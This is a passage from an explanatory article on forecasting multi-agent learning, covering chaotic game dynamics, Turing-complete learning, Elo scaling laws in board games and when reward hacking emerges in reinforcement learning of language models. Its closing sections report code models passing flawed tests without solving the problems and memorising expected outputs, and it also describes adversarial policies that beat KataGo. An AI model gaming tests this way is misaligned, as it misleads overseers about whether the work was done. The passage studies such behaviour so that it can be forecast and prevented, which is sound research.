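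They also prove a more general result for zero-sum games under the smooth equation. If some Nash equilibrium uses every strategy, play returns close to its starting point infinitely often from almost every starting mix. If none does, the strategies that no equilibrium uses die out. For example, a fourth hand sign that lost to the other three would disappear whatever the starting mix. In these games, an analyst can tell from the payoff table alone which strategies will vanish, but cannot predict the mix of the remaining strategies at a given time.

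### Chaos in games drawn at random

In rock-paper-scissors, the timing error grows in proportion to time, so a measurement ten times as precise gives a forecast that lasts about ten times as long. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so the same improvement extends the forecast by only a fixed amount of time.

Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated random two-player games to find out how common chaos is. Each player had 50 possible moves, with payoffs drawn from a bell curve and then fixed. Each player kept a score, Q, for every move. At every step, the player reduced each score by a fraction α, so a large α means a short memory, and added the move's expected payoff against the opponent's current move probabilities. The player then chose moves with probabilities proportional to e^(βQ), where β sets how strongly the player favours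 high scores. The learning process was deterministic once the payoffs were drawn.

The outcome depended mainly on memory and on the correlation between the two players' payoffs, which runs from −1 in a zero-sum game to 0 when the payoffs are unrelated. Players with short memories and nearly zero-sum payoffs settled on fixed strategies, while the strategies of players with long memories and unrelated payoffs cycled or became chaotic. The most complicated chaos appeared with long memories and a correlation of about −0.6, and Galla and Farmer say they do not understand why. In one such run, a move would be highly probable in bursts, separated by long periods in which its probability fell as low as 10⁻⁷².

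They describe this behaviour as "effectively random", although the learning rule contains no randomness and a person who knew the payoffs and the current scores could calculate the next step exactly. The behaviour seems random to an observer who has only a record of past play. Such an observer could forecast by finding a past moment that resembles the present one and seeing what happened next. If the motion has two independent dimensions, and a good match means agreeing to within a tenth of the range in each, about one past moment in 100 will match. With 20 dimensions, only about one in 10²⁰ will, and no record is long enough to rely on finding one.

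Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the experiment to more than two players. The payoff tables grow so fast (ten players with ten moves each need 100 billion payoffs) that the simulations stopped at five players with four moves each, and the researchers relied on a calculation for games with infinitely many moves. They found that when payoffs are unrelated, play settles on a single resting point only if α/β exceeds √(e(p − 1)), where p is the number of players and e is about 2.72. This threshold is 1.65 for two players and 4.95 for ten. In zero-sum games, two players settle down with any amount of memory loss, but play among three or more can be chaotic over a range of settings.

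When the players' interests were aligned and their memory was long, play settled at one of several possible points instead of becoming chaotic. An observer would have trouble predicting which one, much as with AlphaZero's two replies to the Ruy Lopez, but could expect the players to stay there.

These experiments can also be used for forecasting. Galla and Farmer point out that one can estimate whether learning will settle by finding where a game and a learning rule fall on their map of stable and unstable conditions. Sanders and colleagues compare this to the Reynolds number, which engineers use to estimate whether a fluid will flow smoothly or become turbulent without tracing each eddy.

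It is less clear how well the map applies to real games, partly because a random table has no layers of skill and most self-play agents are neural networks that don't keep a separate score for every move. Later work has also qualified the finding that more players mean more chaos. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* (2023) examined agents that each play only against their neighbours in a network. The amount of random exploration needed to stabilise learning depended on the number of agents when every agent played every other, but not when they were arranged in a ring. A designer who wants predictable behaviour can therefore limit who competes with whom instead of limiting the number of agents.

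Whether "most games are chaotic" is true also depends on which games one counts. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) proves that, among games with at least one pure Nash equilibrium (where each player sticks to a single move), simple ways of adapting reach such an equilibrium in all but a small fraction. This doesn't contradict the chaos results, because it leaves out games without a pure equilibrium and uses other learning rules. On the other side, *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick game* (2026) studies many players with random influences on one another, and learners in that setting generally fail to find the best possible strategies.

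Small games can also be chaotic, but usually more mildly. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017) classified every game with two players and two moves in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*. If the players' best replies form a cycle and both players adapt quickly, the result is often a cycle or low-dimensional chaos. Pangallo and colleagues suggest that a player could guess the pattern in this chaos and exploit it, because it is nearly cyclical. If the best replies do not form a cycle, fast learners settle near a Nash equilibrium.

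### A game that can run any computer program

Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022) showed in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* that replicator dynamics can simulate a computer. This puts a limit on prediction that more precise numbers cannot overcome, whereas in a chaotic system more precision can always extend a forecast at least a little.

Their proof uses the Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows a finite set of rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. Some machines eventually stop, or "halt", and others run for ever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell, for every machine and every input, whether the machine will halt. Mathematicians therefore call this question, the halting problem, undecidable. It remains undecidable for a single universal machine, which can imitate any other machine when given a description of it as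 input.

The construction starts from work on whether a moving fluid could compute. *Turing universality of the incompressible Euler equations and a conjecture of Moore* (Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas, 2021) built a set of polynomial equations that moves a point around a 17-dimensional sphere, the surface of a ball in 18 dimensions. Each input to a universal Turing machine has its own starting point, and each output has its own region of the sphere. The point enters a region if and only if the machine halts with that output. *Towards a Fluid computer* (2024) defines a Turing-complete system by essentially this correspondence and notes that the long-term path of such a system is undecidable in general.

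Replicator dynamics works with shares, which must be positive and add up to 1, so Andrade and colleagues had to convert the equations. They first extended the motion from the sphere to the 18-dimensional space around it and added a term that pulls points towards the sphere. On the sphere, a point's squared distance from the centre, s, is 1. Under the new equations, s changes at the rate 2s(1 − s), so it rises when it is below 1 and falls when it is above. They then shifted the system to make every coordinate positive and checked that the coordinates would stay positive.

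Finally, they turned these equations into a payoff matrix with a method from their earlier paper, *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* (2021). That paper had used the method to make learners trace the butterfly-shaped path of the Lorenz system, a famous example of chaos. The conversion is exact, but it needs more strategies than the polynomials have distinct products of variables. For 18 variables and degree 58, they give a limit of about 1.25 × 10¹⁷ strategies.

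Because the conversion preserves every path, learning in this game enters a certain set of mixes if and only if the machine halts. If a program could always determine whether learning from a given starting mix ever reaches a given set of this kind, it would also solve the halting problem. So no such program can exist, even for this one game.

### How much the theorem rules out

If learning enters the set, a precise enough simulation will eventually show it, but no general procedure can confirm every case in which learning stays outside forever. The theorem therefore mainly limits proofs of permanent bounds. It still allows proofs for particular games, such as the one for rock-paper-scissors that uses the conserved product. It also doesn't affect bounds that designers enforce, for example by making the software block certain actions.

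Andrade and colleagues also conclude that it is undecidable in general whether learning converges to an equilibrium, since that is a special case of reaching a set. This step is weaker than the rest of their argument, because a special case of an undecidable problem can be decidable, and the sets in their construction represent halted programs, not equilibria. They say that the undecidability may not hold for specific games or learning rules.

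Undecidability does little to limit predictions about a particular training run. No method can determine whether every program halts, but programmers can prove that particular programs do, such as one that counts down from ten. A training run also has a fixed number of steps and runs on a machine with finite memory. Running the same code with the same random seed will show whether the agents reach a certain strategy before the run ends. However, this takes as much computation as the training itself, and designers would like an answer beforehand. The undecidability of the halting problem does not determine whether they could get one with less computation.

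The construction also differs greatly from ordinary training, because its equations run in continuous time while learning algorithms update in discrete steps. For multiplicative weights, Andrade and colleagues proved only that, for any fixed k, the algorithm with a small enough step size can simulate every machine whose halting we can determine within k steps. Their bound on the gap between the algorithm and the continuous equation grows exponentially with the number of steps, so they could not extend the proof to machines with no time limit.

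Numerical precision is another obstacle. A Turing machine's tape can hold any amount of information, and the smooth system has to fit all of it into 18 coordinates of limited size, so it must rely on ever finer differences in their values. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) includes a hand-built network with a similar scheme, which stores its memory in the digits of a number. On a real computer, errors ruined the calculation after the network had removed about eight items. Another design in the same library stores only zeros and ones and works exactly, so limited precision rules out only some ways of building a computer out of a network.

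None of this proves that ordinary games are free of the problem. The 10¹⁷ strategies are an upper limit on what is needed, and Andrade and colleagues expect that much smaller games would be enough. They left open whether multiplicative weights is Turing complete. They also note that learning in steps often behaves worse than smooth learning, since it can be chaotic in games where smooth learning cannot be.

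### Averages and regret

Even when the path is chaotic or undecidable, the learner's overall performance can have a simple limit. In the theory of learning in games, regret is the amount by which the best single strategy, played throughout, would have out-earned the learner. Designers of environment generators use the word differently. Dividing the replicator equation by x_i, the share of strategy i, shows that ln x_i grows at exactly the rate at which strategy i out-earns the average. The strategy's total advantage over a run is therefore the final value of ln x_i minus its starting value. Since a share cannot exceed 1, this total is at most ln(1/x_i(0)).

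A strategy that starts with a quarter of the population can therefore never outscore the average by more than 1.39 points in total, however long learning goes on. If a learner starts with equal shares of 10¹⁷ strategies, the limit is only about 39 points. So even in the game that imitates a computer, the learner is guaranteed to do almost as well, per unit of time, as its best fixed strategy. This bound on results hardly restricts behaviour. In rock-paper-scissors, a population that cycles forever and one that rests at equal shares both satisfy it.

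Averages can also be predictable. In rock-paper-scissors, ln x₁ returns to the same value after each cycle, so its growth rate, x₃ − x₂, averages zero over the cycle. Paper and scissors therefore have the same average share. By the same argument, rock's average share equals theirs, so each is one third.

Something similar holds in a game that is truly chaotic. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2022), in *Unpredictable Dynamics in Congestion Games*, studied a large population that chooses each day between two roads, where a road costs more the more people use it. Let x be the share of drivers on the first road, b the share at the Nash equilibrium, and a the strength of the drivers' reaction to yesterday's costs. With no memory loss, the next day's share is:

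x / (x + (1 − x)e^(a(x − b)))

Suppose b = 0.4, a = 35, and 20 per cent of drivers use the first road on the first day. On the second day 99.6 per cent use it, on the third almost nobody does, and on the fourth 22 per cent do. The average over the first three days is very close to 40 per cent. The average converges to b whenever both roads start with some drivers, although the daily figures never settle.

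Bielawski and colleagues also found that forgetting can remove the chaos. If drivers discount past costs by a fraction σ per day and react strongly enough, play ends up alternating between two values whenever b lies between (1 − σ)/(2 − σ) and 1/(2 − σ). For σ = 0.5, this range runs from a third to two thirds and includes b = 0.4. For σ = 0.25, it starts at 0.43, and the game with b = 0.4 is still chaotic.

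*Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond average traffic by showing how to calculate long-run averages of costs, payoffs and regret from the fraction of time that play spends in each range of values. The long-run pattern sometimes depends on the starting point. At a = 26 and b = 0.3868, for example, some starting points lead to a repeating four-day cycle and others to a six-day one, so a forecaster has to know which group the starting point belongs to. A small change in a or b can also change the pattern unpredictably.

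### Working out where learning ends up

Other results try to identify the region where play will end up without following the path to it. They use a graph of every combination of the players' moves, with an arrow from one combination to another whenever a single player can switch between them without doing worse. A sink equilibrium is a group of combinations in which the arrows lead from any member to any other but never out of the group. A coordination game in which two players want to choose the same side of the road has two sink equilibria, one for each side.

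*Preference graphs* (2025) reports that every zero-sum game has exactly one sink equilibrium, which fully determines the region that replicator dynamics is drawn to. In a small zero-sum game, this region can include every combination of strategies, in which case the bound holds but rules nothing out.

In *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) proved that whenever a sink equilibrium is a simple cycle, replicator dynamics that start close enough to it will approach it. A well-known example is Lloyd Shapley's 1964 game, in which two players have three moves each. Learning spirals away from the Nash equilibrium and towards a cycle through six of the nine combinations of moves. Their result depends only on which payoffs are larger than which, so a designer can still rely on it if the exact payoffs are slightly wrong. They also give a fast test of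 whether a proposed cycle is stable, but not a fast way to find all the stable cycles in a large game.

The Nash equilibrium itself is a less reliable forecast. Milionis and colleagues proved in 2023 that no learning process can converge to exactly the Nash equilibria of one particular game. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that this game depends on a numerical coincidence that almost no other game shares. In games without such coincidences, some learning processes always reach an equilibrium. The simplest moves straight toward an equilibrium that has already been found, so calculating each step is as hard as finding the equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every such process has steps that cannot be computed efficiently, unless finding an equilibrium is much easier than computer scientists believe.

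They suggest forecasting the end regions of replicator dynamics instead. They conjecture that fast algorithms can list these regions for any game and determine which region a given starting mix will lead to. Neither conjecture has been proved yet. The undecidability theorem does not directly refute them, because we could know which region learning will end up in and still be unable to say whether it will ever visit some smaller part of that region.

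## Can playing strength be forecast when strategies cannot?

An agent's strength can be predictable even when chaotic learning makes its strategies unpredictable. In several board games, researchers have estimated how much stronger a self-play agent will become with ten times more computation, without knowing how it will play. But a strength rating contains little information about the agent's strategies. The pattern of which strategies beat which adds some information, mainly about how varied play is at different skill levels.

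### Ratings and scaling laws

The Elo system gives each player a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts the result of a game between them. If the ratings are r₁ and r₂, the first player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is:

1 / (1 + 10^((r₂ − r₁)/400))

In the Elo system, a player's expected score is 0.5 against an opponent with the same rating, 0.64 with a lead of 100 points, and 0.91 with a lead of 400. Only the difference between ratings affects the expected score, so researchers usually choose one player, such as a perfect or a random one, and set its rating to zero.

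A scaling law is a simple formula that relates performance to the resources used in training, such as the number of arithmetic operations (compute) or the size of the network. Researchers fit it to small runs and extend it to large ones. In self-play, each tenfold increase in compute often adds the same number of Elo points. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) explains what this means for playing strength. If we define the strength of a player with Elo rating r as γ = 10^(r/400), player 1's expected score against player 2 is γ₁/(γ₁ + γ₂). A gain of 400α points per tenfold increase in compute C then means that γ grows in proportion to C^α.

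### Hex, Connect Four and Pentago

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) tested forecasts of playing strength on Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. Jones trained about 200 networks with the AlphaZero method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and the compute limit rose from 10¹² operations on the smallest board to 10¹⁷ on the largest. Jones stopped at 9×9, the largest board on which an existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly, in order to measure every agent's distance from perfect play.

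For each amount of compute, Jones took the best rating that any agent reached. On every board, this rating started near random play, rose by about 500 points per tenfold increase in compute, and levelled off at perfect play. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. A formula fitted only to the smaller boards accurately predicted the curves for the larger ones, and its error fell exponentially as Jones added boards to the fit.

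Jones also looked for sudden jumps in performance, which might have meant the agents had found some key insight, but saw none. Jones cautions that this may be specific to Hex, which has simple rules. The method could also have missed some jumps, because the curve follows only the best agent at each level of compute and would not change if a weaker agent improved suddenly without overtaking the best one.

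In Jones's Hex experiments, an agent with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two thirds of the time. Jones noticed that the same is true of a toy game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute and the highest number wins. Jones suggested that each Hex agent might have a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, and that the agent that picks the better one wins. But this is only a loose analogy. Neumann and Gros point out that a two-thirds win rate corresponds to α = 1, whereas Jones's ratings imply an α of about 1.3, which would give the agent with double the compute a 71 per cent score.

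Neumann and Gros repeated the exercise with Connect Four and with Pentago, in which players try to line up five pieces on a board whose quarters rotate. When the networks had ample training, playing strength grew as network size to the power 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago. It grew as compute to the power 0.55 in both games, which is about 220 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute. The best network size for a given amount of compute grew as compute to the power 0.62 in Connect Four and 0.63 in Pentago. These relationships held until the agents played almost perfectly.

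With an exponent of 0.55, an agent with twice its opponent's compute scores only 59 per cent. Neumann and Gros do not know why strength grew faster in Hex, though they note that Jones varied network depth and they did not. A designer with a new game could reasonably expect a straight line, but would have to measure its slope.

### Where larger networks became weaker

The upward trend in playing strength with network size can also reverse. In a follow-up, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained agents on checkers and on Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds. Ratings rose steadily with network size up to a point, after which larger networks played worse. Agents trained with other settings achieved higher ratings on Oware, so these Oware agents had not reached perfect play.

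The cause may be which positions the agents see most often. Connect Four and Pentago begin with an empty board, and the number of possible positions grows as pieces are added, so the most frequent positions come early. In Oware and checkers, captures remove pieces, and many games pass through the same few positions near the end. The larger Oware networks evaluated these late positions better but the early ones worse, even though the opening matters more and a simple search can handle the ending. The largest network first learned the early positions and then partly forgot them.

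A forecaster who had only the smaller Oware networks would have confidently predicted further gains. The rules did contain a possible warning, since captures empty the board. But Neumann and Gros found this explanation only after the reversal, and it is based on two games. They also say that simply removing late positions from training would not solve the problem.

### Forecasts for language models and generated levels

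Recent work extends these methods beyond board games. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained language models on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Because the share of problems solved cannot exceed 1, they used an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run (hours of work by one graphics processor) closely predicted the next 50,000. The ceiling depended on apparently minor choices. For example, calculating the network's final layer with more precise numbers raised it from 0.52 to 0.61.

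A curve can fit the observed scores well and still forecast poorly. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a straight line and an S-shaped curve both matched the scores well over the range used for fitting, but they diverged beyond it. The better predictor varied between training runs and benchmarks. The average over five benchmarks was smoother than some of the individual scores, so a forecast of the average may be accurate while a forecast for a particular skill fails.

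*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) is the most thorough recent test of whether playing strength can be forecast. It used two single-player games with program-generated levels: Starpilot, a space shooter, and Craftax, a game of survival and exploration. To calculate Elo ratings without opponents, the researchers had every agent play the same 1,024 held-out levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win. They then fitted a line to the ratings from runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations. At 10¹⁸ operations, the line's predictions were within 45 points of the best ratings. At 10¹⁹, they were about 80 points too high in both games, an error of 11 percentage points in the win rate. The trend may be starting to flatten, or the one configuration tried at that scale may not have been the best. Forecasts of the average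 score, the usual measure in reinforcement learning, were much worse.

### How a straight line can hide a change of strategy

Suppose a learner in a war game can either rush the enemy or lay siege. It always uses whichever strategy wins more often against a fixed opponent rated zero, and it improves at both with training:

| Compute | Rush wins | Siege wins | Learner plays | Learner's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
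| 1 | 40% | 10% | rush | −70 |
| 2 | 45% | 35% | rush | −35 |
| 4 | 47% | 50% | siege | 0 |
| 8 | 48% | 55% | siege | 35 |

The rating rises by 35 points with each doubling of compute, although the learner's play changes completely between the second row and the third. This doesn't depend on the particular numbers chosen, because a learner that prefers the better strategy will switch when the two are about equally good, so the switch hardly changes its results. The rating would jump only if the learner suddenly found a strategy much better than the one it was using. A jump is therefore a reason to look for a new strategy, but we can't infer from a smooth curve that strategies have stayed the same.

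A switch of this kind happened in Craftax. The agents first improved by learning to fight. With about 10¹⁴ operations they rarely entered the dungeon, whose door is hidden inside a mountain, but with three times as much compute they had learned to enter it and largely stopped fighting, even though fights still earned reward. Zheng and colleagues noticed the switch because a larger network fell behind a smaller one and later regained the lead. They suspect that the smaller network benefited because it could play more games on the same compute, and that changing skills did not require more capacity. They fitted the Elo line only from 10¹⁵ operations, after the switch. Partly because of this episode, they doubt that one scaling law will hold for every environment.

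Hex agents also learned skills that the smooth curves do not show. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, tested 21 saved versions of one of Jones's best agents on positions that it could win only by using a known pattern. One such pattern is the "bridge", in which two stones have two empty cells between them and the player answers an attack on one cell by taking the other. The agent learned to use the bridge about 60 per cent of the way through training. The factors that determine a chess agent's evaluations can also change while it keeps getting stronger. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that early in training the network's evaluations depended mainly on the pieces each side had, and that king safety and mobility became important relatively late.

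### What a single number leaves out

Elo assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. In rock-paper-scissors it gives all three strategies the same rating, so it predicts an even contest between rock and paper, which paper always wins. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that near-copies of an agent can distort the ratings. If a second scissors player joins a tournament of rock, paper and scissors, rock wins two of its three games and paper only one. Rock then has a higher rating than paper but still loses to it every time. Self-play populations often contain many near-copies because they consist of saved versions of the same agent.

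*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) proves that Elo can fail to rank players in order of strength even in some simple games without cycles. These problems do not seem to explain the straight lines in Hex. Jones also rated every agent by its results against a single top agent, which avoids the problem of cycles. The resulting curve was noisier but similar in shape, with a slope of 600 points instead of 510.

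### The spinning top

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, describe strategies by their overall strength and the cycles they form. They propose that the games people enjoy share a structure. Very weak strategies form few cycles, because almost all of them lose in much the same way. Cycles are common at middling strength, where many styles beat some rivals and lose to others, and become rare again near perfect play. A plot with strength on the vertical axis and the number of cyclic strategies on the horizontal axis looks like a spinning top.

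In their exact version, a game is a k-layered game of skill if its strategies can be divided into k layers, L₁ to L_k, that meet two conditions. Every strategy in a layer beats every strategy in all later layers, so cycles can occur only within a layer. The layers must also grow in size up to some layer L_z and shrink after it. (Any finite game meets the definition with k = 1, but then the layers convey nothing.)

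For example, we can add two strategies to rock-paper-scissors: an expert that beats all the others and a quitter that loses to all the others. The game now has three layers, with the expert at the top, rock, paper and scissors in the middle, and the quitter at the bottom. A learner that only has to beat the latest opponent may keep cycling through the middle layer. But if the population contains both rock and paper and the learner must beat both, it has to play the expert strategy.

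Czarnecki and colleagues prove a general version of this. In a layered game, training that repeatedly replaces a member of the population with a strategy that beats all the current members will eventually reach the highest layer, as long as the population is at least as large as the largest layer. A population that size is sufficient but not always necessary. In the example, the largest layer has three strategies, but a population of two was enough. A smaller population may also be enough once the agents have climbed past the largest layer.

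The middle can be very wide. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In their proof, each player uses its early stones to signal an identity number, and a table then determines which of the two plays to win and which plays to lose. Nobody would play like this, but the strategies are legal, and there are too many for designers to train against every one.

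### Nash clustering and the tests

Real games rarely divide into perfect layers, so Czarnecki and colleagues use a looser method called Nash clustering. They start with a table of how each strategy fares against every other and find a Nash equilibrium, usually a mixture of several strategies. Those strategies form the first cluster. They remove that cluster from the table and repeat until no strategies are left. If there are several equilibria, they choose the one that spreads its weight most evenly. Each cluster as a whole does at least as well as any later one, and its size measures how cyclic play is at that level. If a population contains a complete cluster, any new strategy that beats every member must belong to a stronger cluster.

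"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" tested the idea on nine games, counting different board sizes separately. They were small versions of Hex, Go and Quoridor, tic-tac-toe, a variant of tic-tac-toe in which making a line loses, Connect Four, and StarCraft II. Each board game had about 1,000 agents, created from search programs of different depths, including some that tried to lose. StarCraft II had 900 agents from the training of DeepMind's AlphaStar. All nine games showed the spinning-top shape. In simulated training, small populations cycled, but populations above a critical size almost always reached the best strategy.

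Some games created for mathematical study did not fit the pattern. In Blotto, where players divide their troops among several battlefields, the clusters kept growing as play improved, because a strong player has to be unpredictable. In the Disc game, which is cyclic throughout, no population size prevented cycling.

The tests cover a tiny share of the possible strategies, since even tic-tac-toe has more than 10⁵⁶⁷. The team's sampling method may also have exaggerated the narrowness near the top. Many of the sampled agents moved at random only when their search failed to settle a position, so those that searched deeper had fewer chances to differ.

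Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in human play, using a collection of over a billion online games. Cycles were most common among players rated 1300 to 1700, and simulated training needed a population of about 50 to avoid getting stuck. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar shape in Xiangqi (Chinese chess). The "strategies" in the chess analysis are ranges of ratings, not styles of play. When two ranges had no games between them, Sanjaya and colleagues filled the gap with the Elo prediction, which assumes no cycles. This could make play look less cyclic at very high and very low ratings, where there are fewer players.

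### How much this bounds

If a game has this shape, a designer can expect strong agents to have fewer distinct ways of beating one another than middling agents, and can plan to keep a large population early in training and perhaps a smaller one later. The theorem does not give the exact population size. Czarnecki and colleagues say there is no simple way to find the size of the largest layer without searching the whole game, and anyone who could search the whole game could solve it directly.

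It is also hard to know how close an agent is to the top. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents to defeat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. The opponents won more than 97 per cent of games by luring KataGo into serious blunders rather than by playing good Go. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help, and versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack remained vulnerable. This does not refute the spinning top, because KataGo is not a perfect player, but it shows that designers cannot assume superhuman strength leaves little room for surprising strategies.

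Even an accurate cluster size does not show how the agents play. The table records only who beats whom, and the analysis treats agents with identical results as duplicates, even if they play very differently. Three strategies in a cluster might be three chess openings, or three ways of crashing an opponent's software, such as the distant move in five-in-a-row. In hide-and-seek, someone who knew only that few strategies could survive among strong players could not have predicted that one of them was riding on boxes.

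### From fixed games to generated tasks

These results come mostly from games with fixed rules, in which both players choose from the same strategies and one player's gain is the other's loss. When a program sets tasks for a learner, usually none of these conditions holds. The setter and the solver have different jobs, and both can earn reward from the same task, so it may be unclear what beating the other would mean. The tasks also change during training, so a higher score may only mean that they have become easier.

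Forecasts worked fairly well for Craftax and Starpilot, which have generated levels, but their generators do not respond to the learner. Forecasting is harder when the system that sets the problems is learning too, because it can make the problems less instructive, while a chess player can choose bad moves but cannot change the game. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, studied a language model that writes theorems for another to prove. If the setter's reward depends only on how often the solver succeeds, the setter gradually learns to write needlessly complicated problems that teach the solver little. In one long run, more than 80 per cent of its theorems ended in a chain of alternatives joined by "or", and progress stalled.

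Bailey and colleagues added a third model, the Guide, which marks down problems that are messy or unrelated to the goal. They measured progress on a fixed set of 3,323 theorems and fitted the same S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues had used. The estimated ceiling was 7 per cent higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning and changed by only about 1 per cent when they left out half the data points at random. A fixed test can therefore make strength measurable, and perhaps predictable, even when the training tasks keep changing. The curve did not help them predict which problems the setter would write. They drafted the Guide's instructions by running a long trial, reading the problems it produced, and telling the Guide to mark down the flaws they found.

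## Can the onset of a known unwanted strategy be forecast?

Once designers have seen an unwanted strategy in a trial run, they can name it, count how often it appears, and try to forecast when it will start in later runs. Researchers have studied this most closely in language models that learn to write code. A program tests the model's code and gives a reward if the code passes. If the tests have a loophole, the model can collect the reward without solving the problem. Two studies from 2026 tried to forecast when this kind of reward hacking would take over. SimHack simulates a training run before it starts, while PRIME looks for warning signs in the model during the run.

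### How training amplifies a rare shortcut

Both studies use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common way to train language models by reinforcement learning. At each training step, the model makes a group of attempts at each of several problems. To weight each attempt in the update, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes attempts with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely.

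When an attempt can only succeed or fail, each success has a weight of √(n⁻/n⁺), where n⁺ and n⁻ are the numbers of successes and failures in the group. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that a rare success has a large effect even if the model succeeded by luck. In a group of 16, a lone success has a weight of 3.9, while each of eight successes has a weight of 1. A hack that passes the tests gets a weight of 3.9 if the 15 honest attempts in its group fail, but no weight if they all pass, because all the rewards are then equal. How fast a hack spreads therefore depends partly on how well the model is doing at the real task.

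A hack also has to appear before training can reward it. If each attempt has a probability of 0.001 of being a hack, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or 1.6 per cent, in a group of 16 and 6.2 per cent in a group of 64. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses a simple case with one right and one wrong response, in which GRPO changes nothing until a group contains both. At a probability of 0.001, that takes an average of 63 groups of 16 or 16 groups of 64. Both come to about 1,000 attempts, so with larger groups the hack appears in fewer training steps but after about the same number of attempts.

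### Why the starting frequency is not enough

The obvious forecast is that the more often a model hacks before training, the sooner hacking will take over. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) gives some support for this. The company, which hosts AI training runs, trained a model with a billion parameters to write stories about an ancient forest. In each run it secretly rewarded one particular word:

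| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Even the word "Tuesday", which has nothing to do with forests, appeared in 47.7 per cent of stories by step 100. Prime Intellect concludes that no shortcut is rare enough to be safe, and that rare ones only take longer to emerge.

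The evidence on rare words is thin, though. All six frequencies fit a sample of 640 stories, in which "Tuesday" would have appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. Frequencies estimated from such small counts can easily be wrong by a factor of two. Even the 0.16 per cent for "Tuesday" is not very rare. A run of 100 steps with 128 stories each produces 12,800 stories, so a shortcut with a probability of one in a million per story would appear in only about 1.3 per cent of such runs.

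Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, replaced the frequency with a count that also depends on the length of the run. They trained small language models on puzzles in which the right action was rare, and in each run the model learned that action everywhere or not at all. The outcome depended on the expected number of groups in which the action would succeed, which they could calculate before training. About 35 such groups gave even odds of learning the action. An action with a probability of 0.001 would need about 2,200 groups of 16 or 560 groups of 64 to reach that number. The threshold changed with the learning rate and the size of the model. The rare action in these puzzles was also the desired one, but GRPO would treat a rewarded hack in the same way.

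Starting frequency was a much worse predictor of onset in *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), which defines onset as the first step at which at least half of all attempts were hacks. A model that hacked more often before training could take substantially longer to reach onset than one that hacked less often. Changing the learning rate, the order of the problems or the number of attempts also greatly changed when the same starting model reached onset, and onset times differed even between runs with identical settings.

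Another experiment by Prime Intellect helps explain this. The company gave a hidden reward for the word "silver" while the model worked on a visible task, which was to meet a list of requirements such as writing five sentences without commas. The prompts and hidden reward stayed the same across runs, so "silver" started at the same frequency, and only the scoring of the visible task changed. When the model had to meet every requirement at once, which it almost never did, "silver" reached half of the responses at step 38. When only the easiest requirement counted, which the model always met, "silver" reached that level at step 47. With seven requirements and partial credit, it did so at step 77. If the model cannot improve its score on the visible task, the differences in reward within a group of responses come almost entirely from the shortcut.

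A single starting frequency can also combine behaviours that will develop differently. In one of Deng and colleagues' coding environments, the model could earn the reward by passing only the example tests shown in the problem. Many early programs were wrong but happened to pass those tests. Programs that had plainly memorised the expected outputs were much rarer, but memorising later became dominant.

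### How SimHack simulates a training run

For each problem i and training step t, SimHack tracks the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, a hack or something else, written together as S_{i,t}. It leaves out the billions of values inside the network. The researchers estimate the starting probabilities by sampling many attempts from the model before training.

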